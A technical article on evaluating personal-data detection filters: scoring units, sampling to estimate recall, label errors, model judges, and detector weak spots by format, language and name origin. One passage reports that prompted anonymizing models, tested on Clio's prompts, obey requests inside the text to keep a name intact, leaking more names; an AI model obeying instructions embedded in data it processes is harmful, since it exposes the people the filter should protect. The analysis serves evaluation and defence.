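The records a filter deletes are rarely a random sample, so deleting even 5% of a dataset can change its mix of topics. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 chats, of which 1,000 are about health. People describing an illness tend to give personal details, so the filter deletes 300 of the health chats and only 200 of the other 9,000. The dataset loses 5% of its chats overall but 30% of those about health, whose share falls from 10% to 7.4%. The remaining health chats also include proportionally more general questions about vitamins and fewer accounts of someone's own symptoms.

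A language can also lose more of its data than others if a detector raises more false alarms in it. *compar:IA* doesn't break down its deletions by language or topic, so readers can't check for either effect. Losses matter more in the smaller groups. In February 2026 the site's prompts included about 358,000 in French and 1,240 in Danish, and health made up about 3% of the topic labels. The maintainers also suspect that people avoid typing in confidential matters because the site may publish them, and deletion would make such conversations even scarcer in the dataset.

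A publisher can report the share of records removed in each language and topic, which reveals nothing about any individual as long as the groups are large. If the filter removes too many records from a group, people can review the flagged ones and mask them instead of deleting them.

### Checking that a masked task still works

Masking can break a test item without visible damage. Suppose that in the dental clinic's task, "Repair the booking form", the form crashes on names with an apostrophe, and the only clue is a log entry in which Siobhan O'Dowd fails to book. If a mask replaces her name with [NAME], the agent can't see what caused the crash. A substitute such as Carla Finch is worse, because the log then shows a crash on a name the form accepts.

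Masks can also make a task easier or cause grading errors. If an agent has to find which of 40 files exposes a password, it can search the text for the placeholder [PASSWORD]. If the publisher masks the log but not the answer key, the grader may reject every correct answer.

After any change, the publisher therefore needs to check that the reference solution still passes and that a deliberately wrong solution still fails. These checks catch damaged files and mismatched answer keys, but they don't catch a missing clue such as the apostrophe, because whoever wrote the reference solution already knew the cause and the repair works with or without the clue. To catch that, someone who hasn't seen the original must solve the masked version, or the publisher must compare how models perform on the original and masked versions.

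How many personal details can be masked depends on the model. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* measured how many details nine models could do without. For each of 533 prompts, the researchers started from the most heavily masked version and restored details until the model's answer was acceptable. On multiple-choice questions in medicine and law, the model had to answer correctly five times in a row.

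| Model | Details removable from open-ended requests | Details removable from multiple-choice questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model | 19.3% | 32.1% |

A masked test may therefore lower weak models' scores more than strong models' scores and exaggerate the difference between them. The high figures are also somewhat inflated. For open-ended requests, the researchers put the original details back into the answer before judging it, which a user of a published dataset can't do. For multiple choice, they kept only questions that every model had reliably answered without masking.

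Asking a model which details a task needs is less reliable than running the task to find out. When the researchers asked, the models often made a detail vaguer, for example by replacing New York with "a city in the U.S.", when they could have removed it. In other cases they removed details the answer depended on.

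## How recall and precision are measured

What counts as a miss also depends on whether the filter deletes whole records or masks parts of them, so a recall figure means little without knowing what the testers counted.

### What counts as one item

Suppose the dental clinic's booking log mentions two patients. It contains Marta Olin's name four times and her phone number once, and the name of another patient, Ivo Brandt, once. The filter masks everything except the surname in the last mention of Marta Olin. If each word or phone number is one token, the same output can score anything from 0% to 100%:

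| Unit | Items protected | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Span, if any overlap counts | 6 of 6 | 100% |
| Token | 10 of 11 | 91% |
| Span, if only an exact match counts | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| Entity (a name or number, with all its mentions) | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Person | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Record, if the publisher masks spans | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| Record, if the publisher deletes flagged records | 1 of 1 | 100% |

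*The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022), a set of annotated court judgments with its own scoring rules, calculates recall for each entity. A name counts as protected only if the system masks every mention of it, since one visible mention reveals it. The benchmark also scores direct and indirect identifiers separately, because a missed full name identifies the person even if the system masks every date.

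The choice of scoring unit can change which detector scores higher. In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) ran five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages and scored the same output in three ways. Partial matching accepts any overlap with a labeled span of the same type, and exact matching requires the same start and end. Both pool all spans, so common types have the most influence on the score. The macro average computes F1 for each of 51 types of personal data and averages the results, so a rare type counts as much as a common one.

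| Detector | F1, partial | F1, exact | F1, macro average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.145 | 0.063 |
| GLiNER, an older relative of GLiNER2-PII | 0.320 | 0.293 | 0.224 |
| Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.171 | 0.254 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.558 | 0.565 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.602 | 0.619 |

Privacy Filter scores much higher than GLiNER on partial matches but lower on exact ones. Its low macro average probably also comes from using eight broad categories to cover 51 types. Token recall is a closer measure of how much sensitive text stays visible than these scores are.

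*Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures protection separately for each person. Its test covers 675 legal and online texts that mention 1,712 people. After each anonymization, a language model acting as the attacker tried to infer every person's details, such as age, occupation and location, from the remaining text. If a person has *O* details in the original and the attacker still infers *A* of them, that person's protection is 1 − *A*/*O*.

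Suppose one person has eight details and the attacker recovers two, while another has two details and the attacker recovers both. Averaging the share of protected details over people gives (75% + 0%)/2 = 37.5%. Pooling the details gives 1 − 4/10 = 60%, which doesn't show that the second person has no protection at all. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, protection fell as low as 33% even when the software had masked more than 90% of the labeled spans, because the attacker could infer much of the rest from context.

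Measuring recall per test task is usually the strictest choice, because each task contains many records. If a filter has 99% recall per identifier and its misses are independent, it removes every identifier from a task that contains 50 with probability 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 60.5%. To remove every identifier from 95% of such tasks, it would need a recall of 0.95^(1/50) ≈ 99.9% per identifier.

Real misses tend to cluster, which lowers the number of tasks that leak. In 1,000 tasks with 50 identifiers each, a filter with 99% recall misses about 500 identifiers. If the misses were independent, they would affect about 395 tasks. But if the filter missed every identifier in ten tasks with an unfamiliar format and caught all the others, its recall would be the same and only ten tasks would leak. A publisher who releases whole tasks should count leaking tasks directly, because recall per identifier doesn't measure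 how many tasks leak.

### A million records

Suppose a developer has one million records, of which 20,000 are sensitive, and a filter flags 95% of the sensitive records and 1% of the harmless ones. The 1% is the false-positive rate, FP/(FP + TN).

| | Sensitive | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 19,000 | 9,800 | 28,800 |
| Kept | 1,000 | 970,200 | 971,200 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

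Of the 28,800 flagged records, 19,000 are sensitive, so precision is 66%. The filter wrongly flags only one harmless record in 100, but harmless records outnumber sensitive ones 49 to 1, so about a third of the flagged records are harmless.

A filter's precision depends on how common sensitive records are in the data. A filter that catches 95% of sensitive records and wrongly flags 1% of the others would have a precision of 99% on a test set where half the records are sensitive. In a corpus of a million records where one in 1,000 is sensitive, it would catch 950 and raise 9,990 false alarms, for a precision below 9%. Precision measured on a test set full of personal data, such as *REDACT*, whose synthetic records contain 24 labeled items each on average, is therefore a poor guide to precision on a corpus where such data is rare. Synthetic tests can also mislead in other ways, as they did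 for Anthropic's two-step filter for hazardous text.

F2, the variant of F1 that favors recall, is 5 × precision × recall/(4 × precision + recall). Written in counts, the difference between the two is easier to see:

- F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FN + FP)
- F2 = 5TP/(5TP + 4FN + FP)

In F2, one missed record counts as much as four false alarms. The filter in the example has an F1 of 0.78 and an F2 of 0.87. If its precision and recall swapped places, F1 would stay at 0.78 but F2 would fall to 0.70. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* notes that several researchers have proposed F2 for anonymization because privacy should come first. The four-to-one ratio is only a convention, though. A hospital might gladly lose 100 harmless notes to keep one patient's diagnosis out of a public dataset, but that trade would lower its filter's F2.

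### Sampling what the filter kept

In practice, a developer doesn't know that 20,000 of the million records are sensitive. People can read the 28,800 flagged records, or a sample of them, and find that about 19,000 are sensitive. The sensitive records that the filter missed are much harder to count, because only about one in 971 kept records is sensitive.

Lawyers who have to hand over every relevant document in a lawsuit face the same problem, and much of the useful statistics comes from their field. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) uses the term "elusion" for the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant, FN/(FN + TN). In the example, elusion is 1,000/971,200, or about 0.1%. A low elusion doesn't by itself show that a filter works well, because a filter that flagged nothing would have an elusion of only 2%. The developer has to convert elusion into recall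 to judge how much the filter misses.

The simplest way to estimate recall is to draw a random sample from the whole collection, have people label it and compute recall on the sample. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, accuse vendors of grossly exaggerating how accurate this is. Vendors commonly claim a margin of error of ±2% for a sample of 2,400 documents. That margin applies to the estimated share of records that are sensitive, but recall is calculated from only the sensitive records in the sample. If 2% of the collection is sensitive, the sample would contain about 48 sensitive records. If the filter caught 46 of them, estimated recall would be 96%, with a 95% confidence interval from 86% to 99%. A sample of 385, the other popular size, would contain about eight.

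Sampling the flagged and kept records separately, and reading more of the kept ones, is a more efficient way to estimate recall. In *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, Webber (2012) found that drawing 80% of the sample from the unretrieved documents, which correspond to the kept records, came close to giving the narrowest possible confidence interval for recall in a range of simulated cases. This makes the estimate of precision less accurate.

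Suppose people read 300 random kept records and find nothing sensitive. If a share *p* of the kept set is sensitive, each record they draw is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* of them are harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

1. (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
2. *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

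This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of operations on more than 30 patients. Smaller samples can use the exact version, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives for small medical trials.

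With 300 clean records, the bound is 3/300 = 1%. One percent of the kept set is 9,712 records, so recall could be as low as 19,000/(19,000 + 9,712) ≈ 66%. (This matches the filter's precision only because the bound happens to equal its false-positive rate.) The filter's true recall is 95%, but a clean sample of 300 can't show that. To support a higher recall, people have to read more:

| Recall to support | Misses allowed | Share of kept set | Clean sample needed | Chance that this filter's sample is clean |
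| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 66% | 9,712 | 1.00% | 300 | 73% |
| 80% | 4,750 | 0.49% | 610 | 53% |
| 90% | 2,111 | 0.22% | 1,380 | 24% |
| 95% | 1,000 | 0.10% | 2,910 | 5% |

A larger clean sample supports a higher recall, but a larger sample is less likely to be clean. A sample of 2,910 kept records would contain about three sensitive ones. When the sample contains sensitive records, the developer has to replace the 3 in the rule with a larger number: 4.7 for one sensitive record, 6.3 for two and about 17 for ten. Finding ten in a sample of 10,000 puts an upper bound of 0.17% on the missed share, which supports a recall of 92% and is far better evidence than a clean sample of 300.

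Webber points out that people who evaluate their own system have an incentive to keep the sample small, since a small sample often contains no misses and gives an estimated recall of 100%. Small samples also distort the average estimate. In one of Webber's examples, a search had a true recall of 25%, but estimates from samples of 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents averaged 31%.

Stratified sampling puts more of the reading where misses are likely. Suppose 50,000 of the kept records scored just below the filter's threshold and contain 900 of the misses, while the other 921,200 contain 100. If people read 3,000 records chosen at random from the whole kept set, their estimate of the 1,000 total misses has a standard error of about 570. If they instead read 1,500 random records from each group and scale each result up to the size of its group, the standard error falls to about 300. A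 simple random sample would need roughly 10,700 records to reach the same standard error.

The low-scoring group still limits what the developer can guarantee. All 1,500 records sampled from it will probably be harmless, but by the rule of three, up to 0.2% of the group's 921,200 records, or about 1,840, could still be misses. These would be records that the detector got wrong with high confidence, for example because they contain a type of identity number it never learned. The developer therefore can't skip this group when sampling.

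### The OpenClaw audit

In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) used language models to find Reddit posts about security problems with OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own machines. They wanted to keep the flagged posts, whereas a privacy filter removes them, but precision and recall are calculated the same way. Out of more than 25,000 posts, two models agreed in flagging 1,218, and people confirmed 162 of those, a precision of 13%. Akhond and colleagues accepted this because people would read every flagged post anyway, and their prompt favored recall. Requiring both models to agree favored precision instead.

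To check for missed posts, the researchers read 200 random posts that both models had rejected, and judged all 200 irrelevant. By the rule of three, up to 1.5% of such posts could still be relevant. The paper doesn't give the number of posts that both models rejected, but it can't be much above 23,800 (the total of about 25,000 minus 1,218). As many as 357 relevant posts could therefore be missing, more than twice the 162 found, and recall could be as low as 162/(162 + 357) ≈ 31%. This is the worst case the sample allows, and actual recall may be much higher.

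The study also discarded posts that only one model had flagged, but that sample left them out. A second check should have covered them. Akhond and colleagues read 100 posts that the combined filter had flagged and 100 that it had rejected. They found eight relevant posts among the flagged ones and none among the rejected ones, so they reported a recall of 1.000.

The division is correct, but the result depends on eight posts. The calculation also gives the two groups equal weight, although the filter rejected about 20 times as many posts as it flagged. If one of the 100 sampled rejected posts had been relevant, the same calculation would have given a recall of 8/9, or 89%. But at that rate, the filter would have missed about 238 relevant posts among all 23,800 it rejected, and recall would have been about 40%.

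Akhond and colleagues rightly say that their audits are only samples and that readers should treat their counts as lower bounds. To support a recall of 90%, they would have needed a clean sample of nearly 4,000 rejected posts.

### Categories and intervals

An overall recall figure can hide poor recall in one category. On the invented sentences that de Bourcy and colleagues used, Privacy Filter's overall recall was 86% when the explanation came first, but its recall was 100% for account numbers and 41% for addresses. For someone publishing delivery records, the address figure is more relevant than the overall one.

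Vats and colleagues grouped items by sensitivity. Presidio's recall was 0.23 for the least sensitive group, which includes cities and job titles, and 0.07 for the most sensitive, which includes health and religion. The other four detectors did best on the most sensitive group. Vats and colleagues warn that this may be partly because the synthetic text states such facts plainly.

Splitting the results also leaves fewer examples behind each figure, which makes the figure less certain. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the United States, asks test makers to report results as fractions as well as percentages, with a 95% confidence interval. In its worked example, a test detects 44 of 51 cases, a recall (called sensitivity in medicine) of 86.3%, with an interval from 74.3% to 93.2%. Vats and colleagues had people check the labels on only ten items of each type in their dataset. By the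 exact formula, even ten correct labels out of ten allow an error rate as high as 26% for that type.

The method of calculating the interval also matters, especially when people find few misses. A common method assumes that the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. Webber applied it to a 2009 document-search contest and got an impossible upper limit of 107% for a team whose estimated recall was 78%. Webber's recommended method, which uses probability distributions for the number of relevant documents in each group, gave an interval of 45% to 93%. The lower end, which is what matters to a publisher, was 33 points below the estimate.

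### Errors in the answer key

All these calculations assume that the people who label the records are right. When sensitive records are rare, even a small error rate can badly distort an estimate. Suppose a reviewer reads 10,000 of the kept records in the million-record example and wrongly labels 0.5% of the harmless ones sensitive. The sample contains about ten real misses, but the reviewer reports about 60, and the estimated recall drops from 95% to about 76%. A second reader can correct these false alarms by checking only the 60, but would have to reread the rest of the sample to find sensitive records that the first reviewer overlooked.

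There is often no single correct set of labels to measure a filter against. The annotators of *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* masked 68% of the entities on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points between annotators. The benchmark therefore compares a system with every annotator's choices instead of merging them into one set of labels. In legal search, according to Grossman and Cormack, one expert measured against another expert's labels would score about 65% recall and 65% precision. A filter with a measured recall of 65% may therefore be poor, or it may disagree with the labels about as often as a second expert would.

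Differences in labeling policy can also look like errors. SPY, a synthetic dataset of legal and medical questions, labels only information about the person asking. Privacy Filter also flags details about other people, and its token precision on SPY was initially 41%, with 80% recall. After de Bourcy and colleagues trained it further on a tenth of SPY's training data, both figures reached 96%. Much of the improvement came from the model learning whose details SPY labels.

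The largest correction was to PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic dataset in six European languages. A reading of Privacy Filter's apparent mistakes showed that many were mistakes in the dataset. After some rule-based cleaning, which both rows below include, GPT-5.4 judged the remaining disagreements between Privacy Filter and the dataset, and people checked some of its decisions.

| Disagreement | People's agreement with GPT-5.4 | Action |
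| --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy Filter flagged a span that had no label | 100%, on 100 spans | Excluded about 10,000 spans as missing labels |
| The dataset labeled a span that Privacy Filter did not flag | 85% | Left the labels as they were |

The exclusions changed the scores as follows:

| Labels | Precision (tokens) | Recall (tokens) | F1 (tokens) | F1 (exact spans) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
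| Before correction | 0.940 | 0.980 | 0.960 | 0.926 |
| After correction | 0.968 | 0.981 | 0.974 | 0.942 |

Nearly all of the gain is in precision. De Bourcy and colleagues looked for missing labels only where Privacy Filter had flagged something, so their corrections could remove false alarms but not reveal misses. If neither the dataset nor Privacy Filter marked a name, nobody checked it, and it still counts as correctly ignored text.

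Suppose a dataset contains 1,100 identifiers, but only 1,000 are labeled. A detector finds 980 of the labeled identifiers and 70 of the unlabeled ones, and it also flags 20 items that aren't identifiers.

| Scoring | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original labels | 980/1,070 = 92% | 980/1,000 = 98% |
| After excluding the 70 missing labels that the detector found | 980/1,000 = 98% | 980/1,000 = 98% |
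| With all 1,100 identifiers labeled | 1,050/1,070 = 98% | 1,050/1,100 = 95% |

The one-sided correction gets precision right but leaves recall too high, because the 30 identifiers that both the dataset and the detector missed are never counted. Correcting the other kind of disagreement would have raised recall even further by removing some labels that Privacy Filter had not flagged. Leaving those labels alone was the cautious choice, because people disagreed with about one in seven of GPT-5.4's decisions on them.

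The correction also makes it harder to compare Privacy Filter with other detectors. If another detector finds sensitive text that the original labels omitted and Privacy Filter did not find, that text still counts as a false alarm under the corrected labels. The size of the correction's effect depends on the dataset. On CredData, the same procedure raised token F1 only from 0.842 to 0.844.

Medical statisticians call this practice discrepant resolution. A laboratory compares a new test with an imperfect older one and uses a third test only on the samples where they disagree. The FDA advises against using the revised results, because they assume without evidence that the first two tests are right whenever they agree. The agency knows of no valid way to estimate recall from the disagreements alone, even if the third test is perfect. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of methods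 for evaluating tests without a perfect standard, reports that experts typically don't recommend discrepant resolution. The remedy is to also check some of the cases where the first two tests agree. For PII-Masking-300k, people could have searched a random sample of the texts for personal data that neither the labels nor Privacy Filter had marked.

By the rule of three, 100% agreement in 100 checks still allows an error rate of up to 3%, or about 300 of the 10,000 excluded spans. The reviewers also knew GPT-5.4's earlier decision, because they were marking whether they agreed with it. Grossman and Cormack compare reviewers in this position to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the person asking. They argue that no sample size can put a limit on the error in that case.

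### When a model grades a model

A model from the same GPT-5 family as the judge, GPT-5.4, had also labeled some of Privacy Filter's training data. If models in that family don't recognize a type of identifier, the filter may never learn it, and the judge won't distinguish the filter's correct flags on it from false alarms. Errors shared by the filter and the judge tend to make the filter look better. The FDA warns of a similar bias when a new test's result helps determine the reference standard.

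Using several models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the test by Oh and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the labels for 380 of the 675 texts, which people then corrected. It also served as the attacker and was one of the six anonymizing models. When the researchers repeated the evaluation with GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 as the attackers, the ranking of the anonymization methods hardly changed, with rank correlations above 0.98. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the choice of attacker, but the protection rates could still be wrong because all three attackers could fail to infer the same details.

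Vats and colleagues had models from three companies grade the quality of their synthetic records. One of the three, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the detectors they tested. The average score was 8 out of 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned valid scores for only 348 of the 500 records, and it gave the highest scores on five of the six criteria. If it tended to fail on the harder records, its average would be too high.

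The judges gave their lowest marks to the labels for how sensitive each item is, and human checks found the same weakness. Agreement on those labels was 90.5%, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.25. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, calculated as (observed − chance)/(1 − chance). These figures imply that chance would have produced about 87% agreement, as happens when one label is much more common than the others. A model that graded these labels by always choosing the most common one could also agree with people most of the time, so a developer who relies on a model as judge needs to report its recall on the rare label, measured against people who haven't seen its answers.

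## Where detectors of personal data miss

Privacy Filter found 98% of the labeled tokens in PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic dataset. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) reports that Privacy Filter found 29% of the identifiers in hospital discharge summaries. Such a gap arises partly because the text is harder for the model and partly because the labels follow a different policy.

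### Missing and distant context

De Bourcy and colleagues tested how much their detector depends on context. They used about 1,200 English examples in each of three forms, with a clue such as "my home landline number" just before the value, just after it, or missing. The figures below are recall.

| Category | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email addresses | 100% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
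| Names | 99.4% | 95.5% | 88.5% |
| Account numbers | 100% | 91.6% | 79.7% |
| Phone numbers | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
| Dates | 89.4% | 49.6% | 22.0% |
| Addresses | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |
| All eight categories | 86.3% | 70.5% | 58.4% |

An email address is recognizable from its format, but a string of digits could represent many things. Some misses in the last column may be correct, since the filter's policy covers only addresses tied to a private person and a bare address is tied to nobody. That doesn't explain the first column, where the filter missed 59% of addresses even though the clue explicitly identified the value.

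It is odd that the filter does worse when the clue comes after the data, since it reads context on both sides. It began as an autoregressive model, which may be why it uses earlier text better. In real datasets, the worst case is probably a spreadsheet export where the word "phone" appears once at the top, followed by hundreds of unlabeled numbers.

Misleading context also causes detectors to miss personal data. Recall was 68.7% on 178 sentences that presented personal data as something else, such as an email address introduced as the title of a painting.

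The test that showed recall falling with distance used aliases. For example, a user says that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number, chats about other things and gives the number much later. More training on such cases might help, but only when the alias and the number are within the filter's range of roughly 1,024 tokens.

One partial remedy is to search the whole record for anything the detector has found once. Burkin's software does this with every string its language model flags, so if the model recognizes a name in one sentence, the software also masks it where it stands alone. This search doesn't help with the marigold number, which appears only once.

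### Unusual formats

De Bourcy and colleagues also rewrote personal data and secrets in ways that hide their usual shape.

| Change | Invented example | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra spaces | 5 55- 01 42 | 63.1% | 69.9% |
| Digits as words | five five five, zero one four two | 67.4% | 71.5% |
| Phonetic alphabet | mike alpha romeo tango alpha | 69.4% | 27.3% |
| Line breaks | An email address spread over three lines | 81.2% | 45.3% |
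| Separators as words | marta[at]example[dot]com | 97.6% | 56.1% |

People sometimes write this way to get past a website's filters, but it can also be unintentional. Speech transcripts may spell out numbers, and text extracted from PDFs often has stray line breaks.

Precision falls sharply when sensitive values are spelled out in the phonetic alphabet, because "charlie" and "oscar" look like names. When line breaks interrupted one profile address, the filter split it into pieces and labeled two of them as people. These errors do little harm if the publisher masks the spans, since the mislabeled words were part of a sensitive value anyway. But replacing the spans with invented values puts a made-up person's name in the middle of a web address.

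Some detectors miss almost all shortened values. In Vats and colleagues' benchmark, Presidio found 23% of complete items but only 2% of partial ones, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of an identity number. GPT-4.1 found 78% of the partial items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. Both models did worse on a third group, obfuscated items, but that group includes placeholders such as "[NAME]", and missing a placeholder does not expose any personal data.

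### Languages other than English

Privacy Filter's recall varied little across the six European languages of PII-Masking-300k, from 94% in Dutch to 97% in French. It was lower on similar texts that De Bourcy and colleagues generated in 13 more languages, ranging from 80% in Hausa to 93% in Portuguese.

The gap between English and other languages was wider on short sentences where the clue came before the value. Recall was 95.6% in English and ranged from 71.5% (Turkish) to 82.1% (Korean) in 11 other languages. The English figure is uncertain because the model card also lists 86.3% for what appears to be the same set of 1,181 sentences. With the lower figure, the gap is 4 to 15 points instead of 14 to 24.

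Vats and colleagues designed their 25-language benchmark to separate the effect of language from other sources of difficulty. It pairs every language with every text format, difficulty level and so on, so that no language gets only easy texts. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 led in all 25 languages and Presidio came last in each, with Privacy Filter and GLiNER in between. A publisher can therefore expect the kind of detector that does best in English to do best in Thai too.

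The benchmark is less useful for estimating how much a record's language lowers recall. The detectors were tested on only 40 records per language, and the records differ in content between languages. The software can change a record's language without changing its details, but Vats and colleagues left that experiment for later.

The worst results come from Uppala, who tested whether Privacy Filter could find people's names, with exact boundaries, in encyclopedia-style sentences. F1 was 0.40 in English, 0.05 in Italian, 0.04 in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian. Many people in such sentences are public figures, whom the filter is supposed to leave alone. This may explain the poor English score, but not why the Ukrainian score is so much lower.

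Uppala checked whether the filter splits words in unfamiliar scripts into too many tokens. Bengali words split into the most tokens, yet Bengali scored 0.20, while Persian words split into only slightly more tokens than English ones. Too little training text in those scripts is a likelier cause. The model card reports a recall of 89% for Russian and 86% for Arabic. This contrast suggests that generated text is an easier test than text people wrote, though the languages and the scoring also differ.

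### Whose names detectors miss

Detectors are more likely to miss names from some parts of the world and leave them in a dataset. In *Enhancing the De-identification of Personally Identifiable Information in Educational Data*, Ji, Shen and colleagues tested detectors on essays from an online course and used surnames to sort the students' names by region. They compared Presidio with Azure AI Language, a paid Microsoft service, and a GPT-4o-mini model they had fine-tuned on a quarter of the essays.

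| Region (names) | Presidio recall | Azure recall | Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Americas (858) | 90.9% | 97.6% | 97.9% |
| Europe (410) | 90.2% | 95.9% | 97.6% |
| Asia (500) | 86.4% | 93.2% | 98.4% |
| Africa (238) | 76.5% | 92.4% | 97.5% |

Azure missed African names about three times as often as American ones, and Presidio about 2.6 times as often, though Presidio's gap was larger in absolute terms. None of the three detectors showed a significant difference between men's and women's names.

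The fine-tuned model showed no significant regional difference either, which is encouraging but not conclusive. It missed six of the 238 African names, but a true miss rate of 5% could also produce so few. The sorting by region is imperfect too, since a Nigerian student with an English surname may count as American.

The names that nobody could assign to a region may matter more. The fine-tuned model missed 97 of the 2,584 names in the comparison by gender and 42 of the 2,006 in the comparison by region. If the smaller set lies within the larger, the model missed 55 of the 578 names without a region, or nearly one in ten.

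Detectors can also miss a name because it resembles another word. Adomite, for example, is a real surname one letter away from the mineral adamite. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) tested models on more than 12,000 such names, each one letter away from a place, an organization, a syndrome, a mineral or a bacterium. They put the names into two-sentence texts that could also be about the thing the name resembled. GPT-5 found 97% of popular American first names and 72% of the lookalikes, including only 12% of those that resembled minerals.

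This is a worst case by design. Volunteers shown some of the names that models often got wrong recognized only 66% of them as people. A wrong category can also be harmless, because a filter that masks places will still hide "Albanir" if the model mistakes the name for Albania. But the models often left the mineral-like names out of their answers, so a filter that relies on those answers would leave the names unmasked.

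Prompted models may also obey instructions in the text they are supposed to clean. Pham and colleagues tested the prompts of Clio, Anthropic's tool for summarizing users' conversations without private details. When the user's message asked for a name to be kept intact, the share of summaries that leaked a lookalike name rose from 3.9% to 18.2%. The same request had no effect on common names. Such requests are routine in chat logs, where people ask a model to edit a letter and leave certain words alone.

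### Another domain or another policy

On SPY's legal and medical questions, where only details about the person asking carry labels, Privacy Filter's F1 was 0.545 without adaptation and 0.962 after training on 10% of the training data. The underlying precision and recall imply the following counts for every 1,000 sensitive tokens:

| | Found | Missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 795 | 205 | 1,125 |
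| After training | 960 | 40 | 37 |

Most of the gain in F1 comes from precision, shown in the last column. If only precision had risen to its new level, F1 would have been 0.87, closing 78% of the gap. De Bourcy and colleagues attribute the low precision to SPY's narrow policy and the low recall to account numbers in odd formats. So, at a rough upper estimate, four-fifths of the gap may reflect a different definition of personal data. The share is probably smaller because some of the false alarms were presumably mistakes.

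The remaining fifth matters more for privacy because it includes the drop in misses from 205 to 40. The higher precision may even weaken privacy, since the adapted filter has learned to leave a sister's name in the text when someone asks about her illness. SPY's labels are therefore unsuitable training data for a publisher who wants to protect everyone mentioned.

In Burkin's tests on hospital notes, Privacy Filter missed most identifiers. It found 32.9% of them in nursing notes and 28.8% in discharge summaries, although 96% of what it flagged in the summaries was correct. Burkin counted as an identifier anything that US health-privacy rules require a hospital to remove, including treatment dates, which Privacy Filter is meant to flag only when they identify someone.

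Policy can't account for all of those misses, because Privacy Filter also missed many names, which are the core of what it is supposed to detect. Of the 29,023 identifiers in the summaries, 12,632 were names that Burkin had inserted where earlier software had left an unexplained blank. Privacy Filter found 8,359 identifiers of all kinds, so it missed at least 4,273 of the inserted names, or more than a third.

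Detectors also did poorly on police reports. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) ran detectors on 1,067 real narratives from across the United States. Privacy Filter left at least one name in 66.6% of the narratives, and Presidio did so in 71.3%. These figures count a narrative as a miss if even one name remains, so recall per mention could be much higher than they suggest.

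*Benchmarking OpenAI's Privacy Filter* (Steele, 2026) reports the lowest recall for Privacy Filter, 10% on web-crawl text, along with 38% on health records. Steele heads AI at Tonic.ai, which sells a rival detector. Burkin has no such stake in the comparison with Tonic.ai, and his results are close to the health-record figure. Neither Burkin nor Uppala tested web-crawl text, so the 10% figure lacks independent support.

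Counting details that a filter isn't meant to flag can also inflate its number of misses. Steele faults Privacy Filter for leaving a tea company's email address for orders in the text, but the filter is meant to flag only email addresses that are personal or reveal who their owner is. Uppala found that the filter had a recall of 49% on financial documents and blames missed details such as employers' names, which aren't among its eight categories.

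### What each remedy can repair

Lowering a detector's threshold recovers items that scored just below it. Steele tried 30 settings of Privacy Filter's transition biases on four short texts with 15 sensitive items. The most aggressive settings recovered 14 of the items, but the filter then flagged five times as much text, including words such as "our" and "please". Lowering the threshold doesn't help when the model misses an item because the clue lies outside its window. A prompted model that returns only a list of names has no threshold to lower, so its user has to change the prompt instead.

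Fine-tuning is the main way to change Privacy Filter's policy, and it works well when the new data resembles the training examples. On SPY, fine-tuning on 1% of the training data raised F1 from 0.545 to 0.879. In Steele's tests, Privacy Filter reached an F1 of 0.92 on health records after training on 500 documents from four domains. On web-crawl text, it reached only 0.82 after training on 10,000 documents, perhaps because each unusual way of writing contact details is too rare to learn quickly.

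The benefit may not carry over to other data, as Ji and colleagues found when they moved from essays to chats between teachers and students.

| GPT-4o-mini | Recall on essays | Recall on chats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted with three examples | 77.8% | 99.3% |
| Fine-tuned on essays | 95.9% | 78.8% |
| Fine-tuned on essays, then on 10 chats | Not tested | 99.0% |

Training on essays made the model better at finding names in essays but much worse at finding them in chats. Ten labeled chats fixed the problem, but it would have been easy to overlook. The fine-tuned model's precision on chats was 99.8%, so a reviewer who checked only the flagged names would have seen almost no errors and none of the names the model missed.

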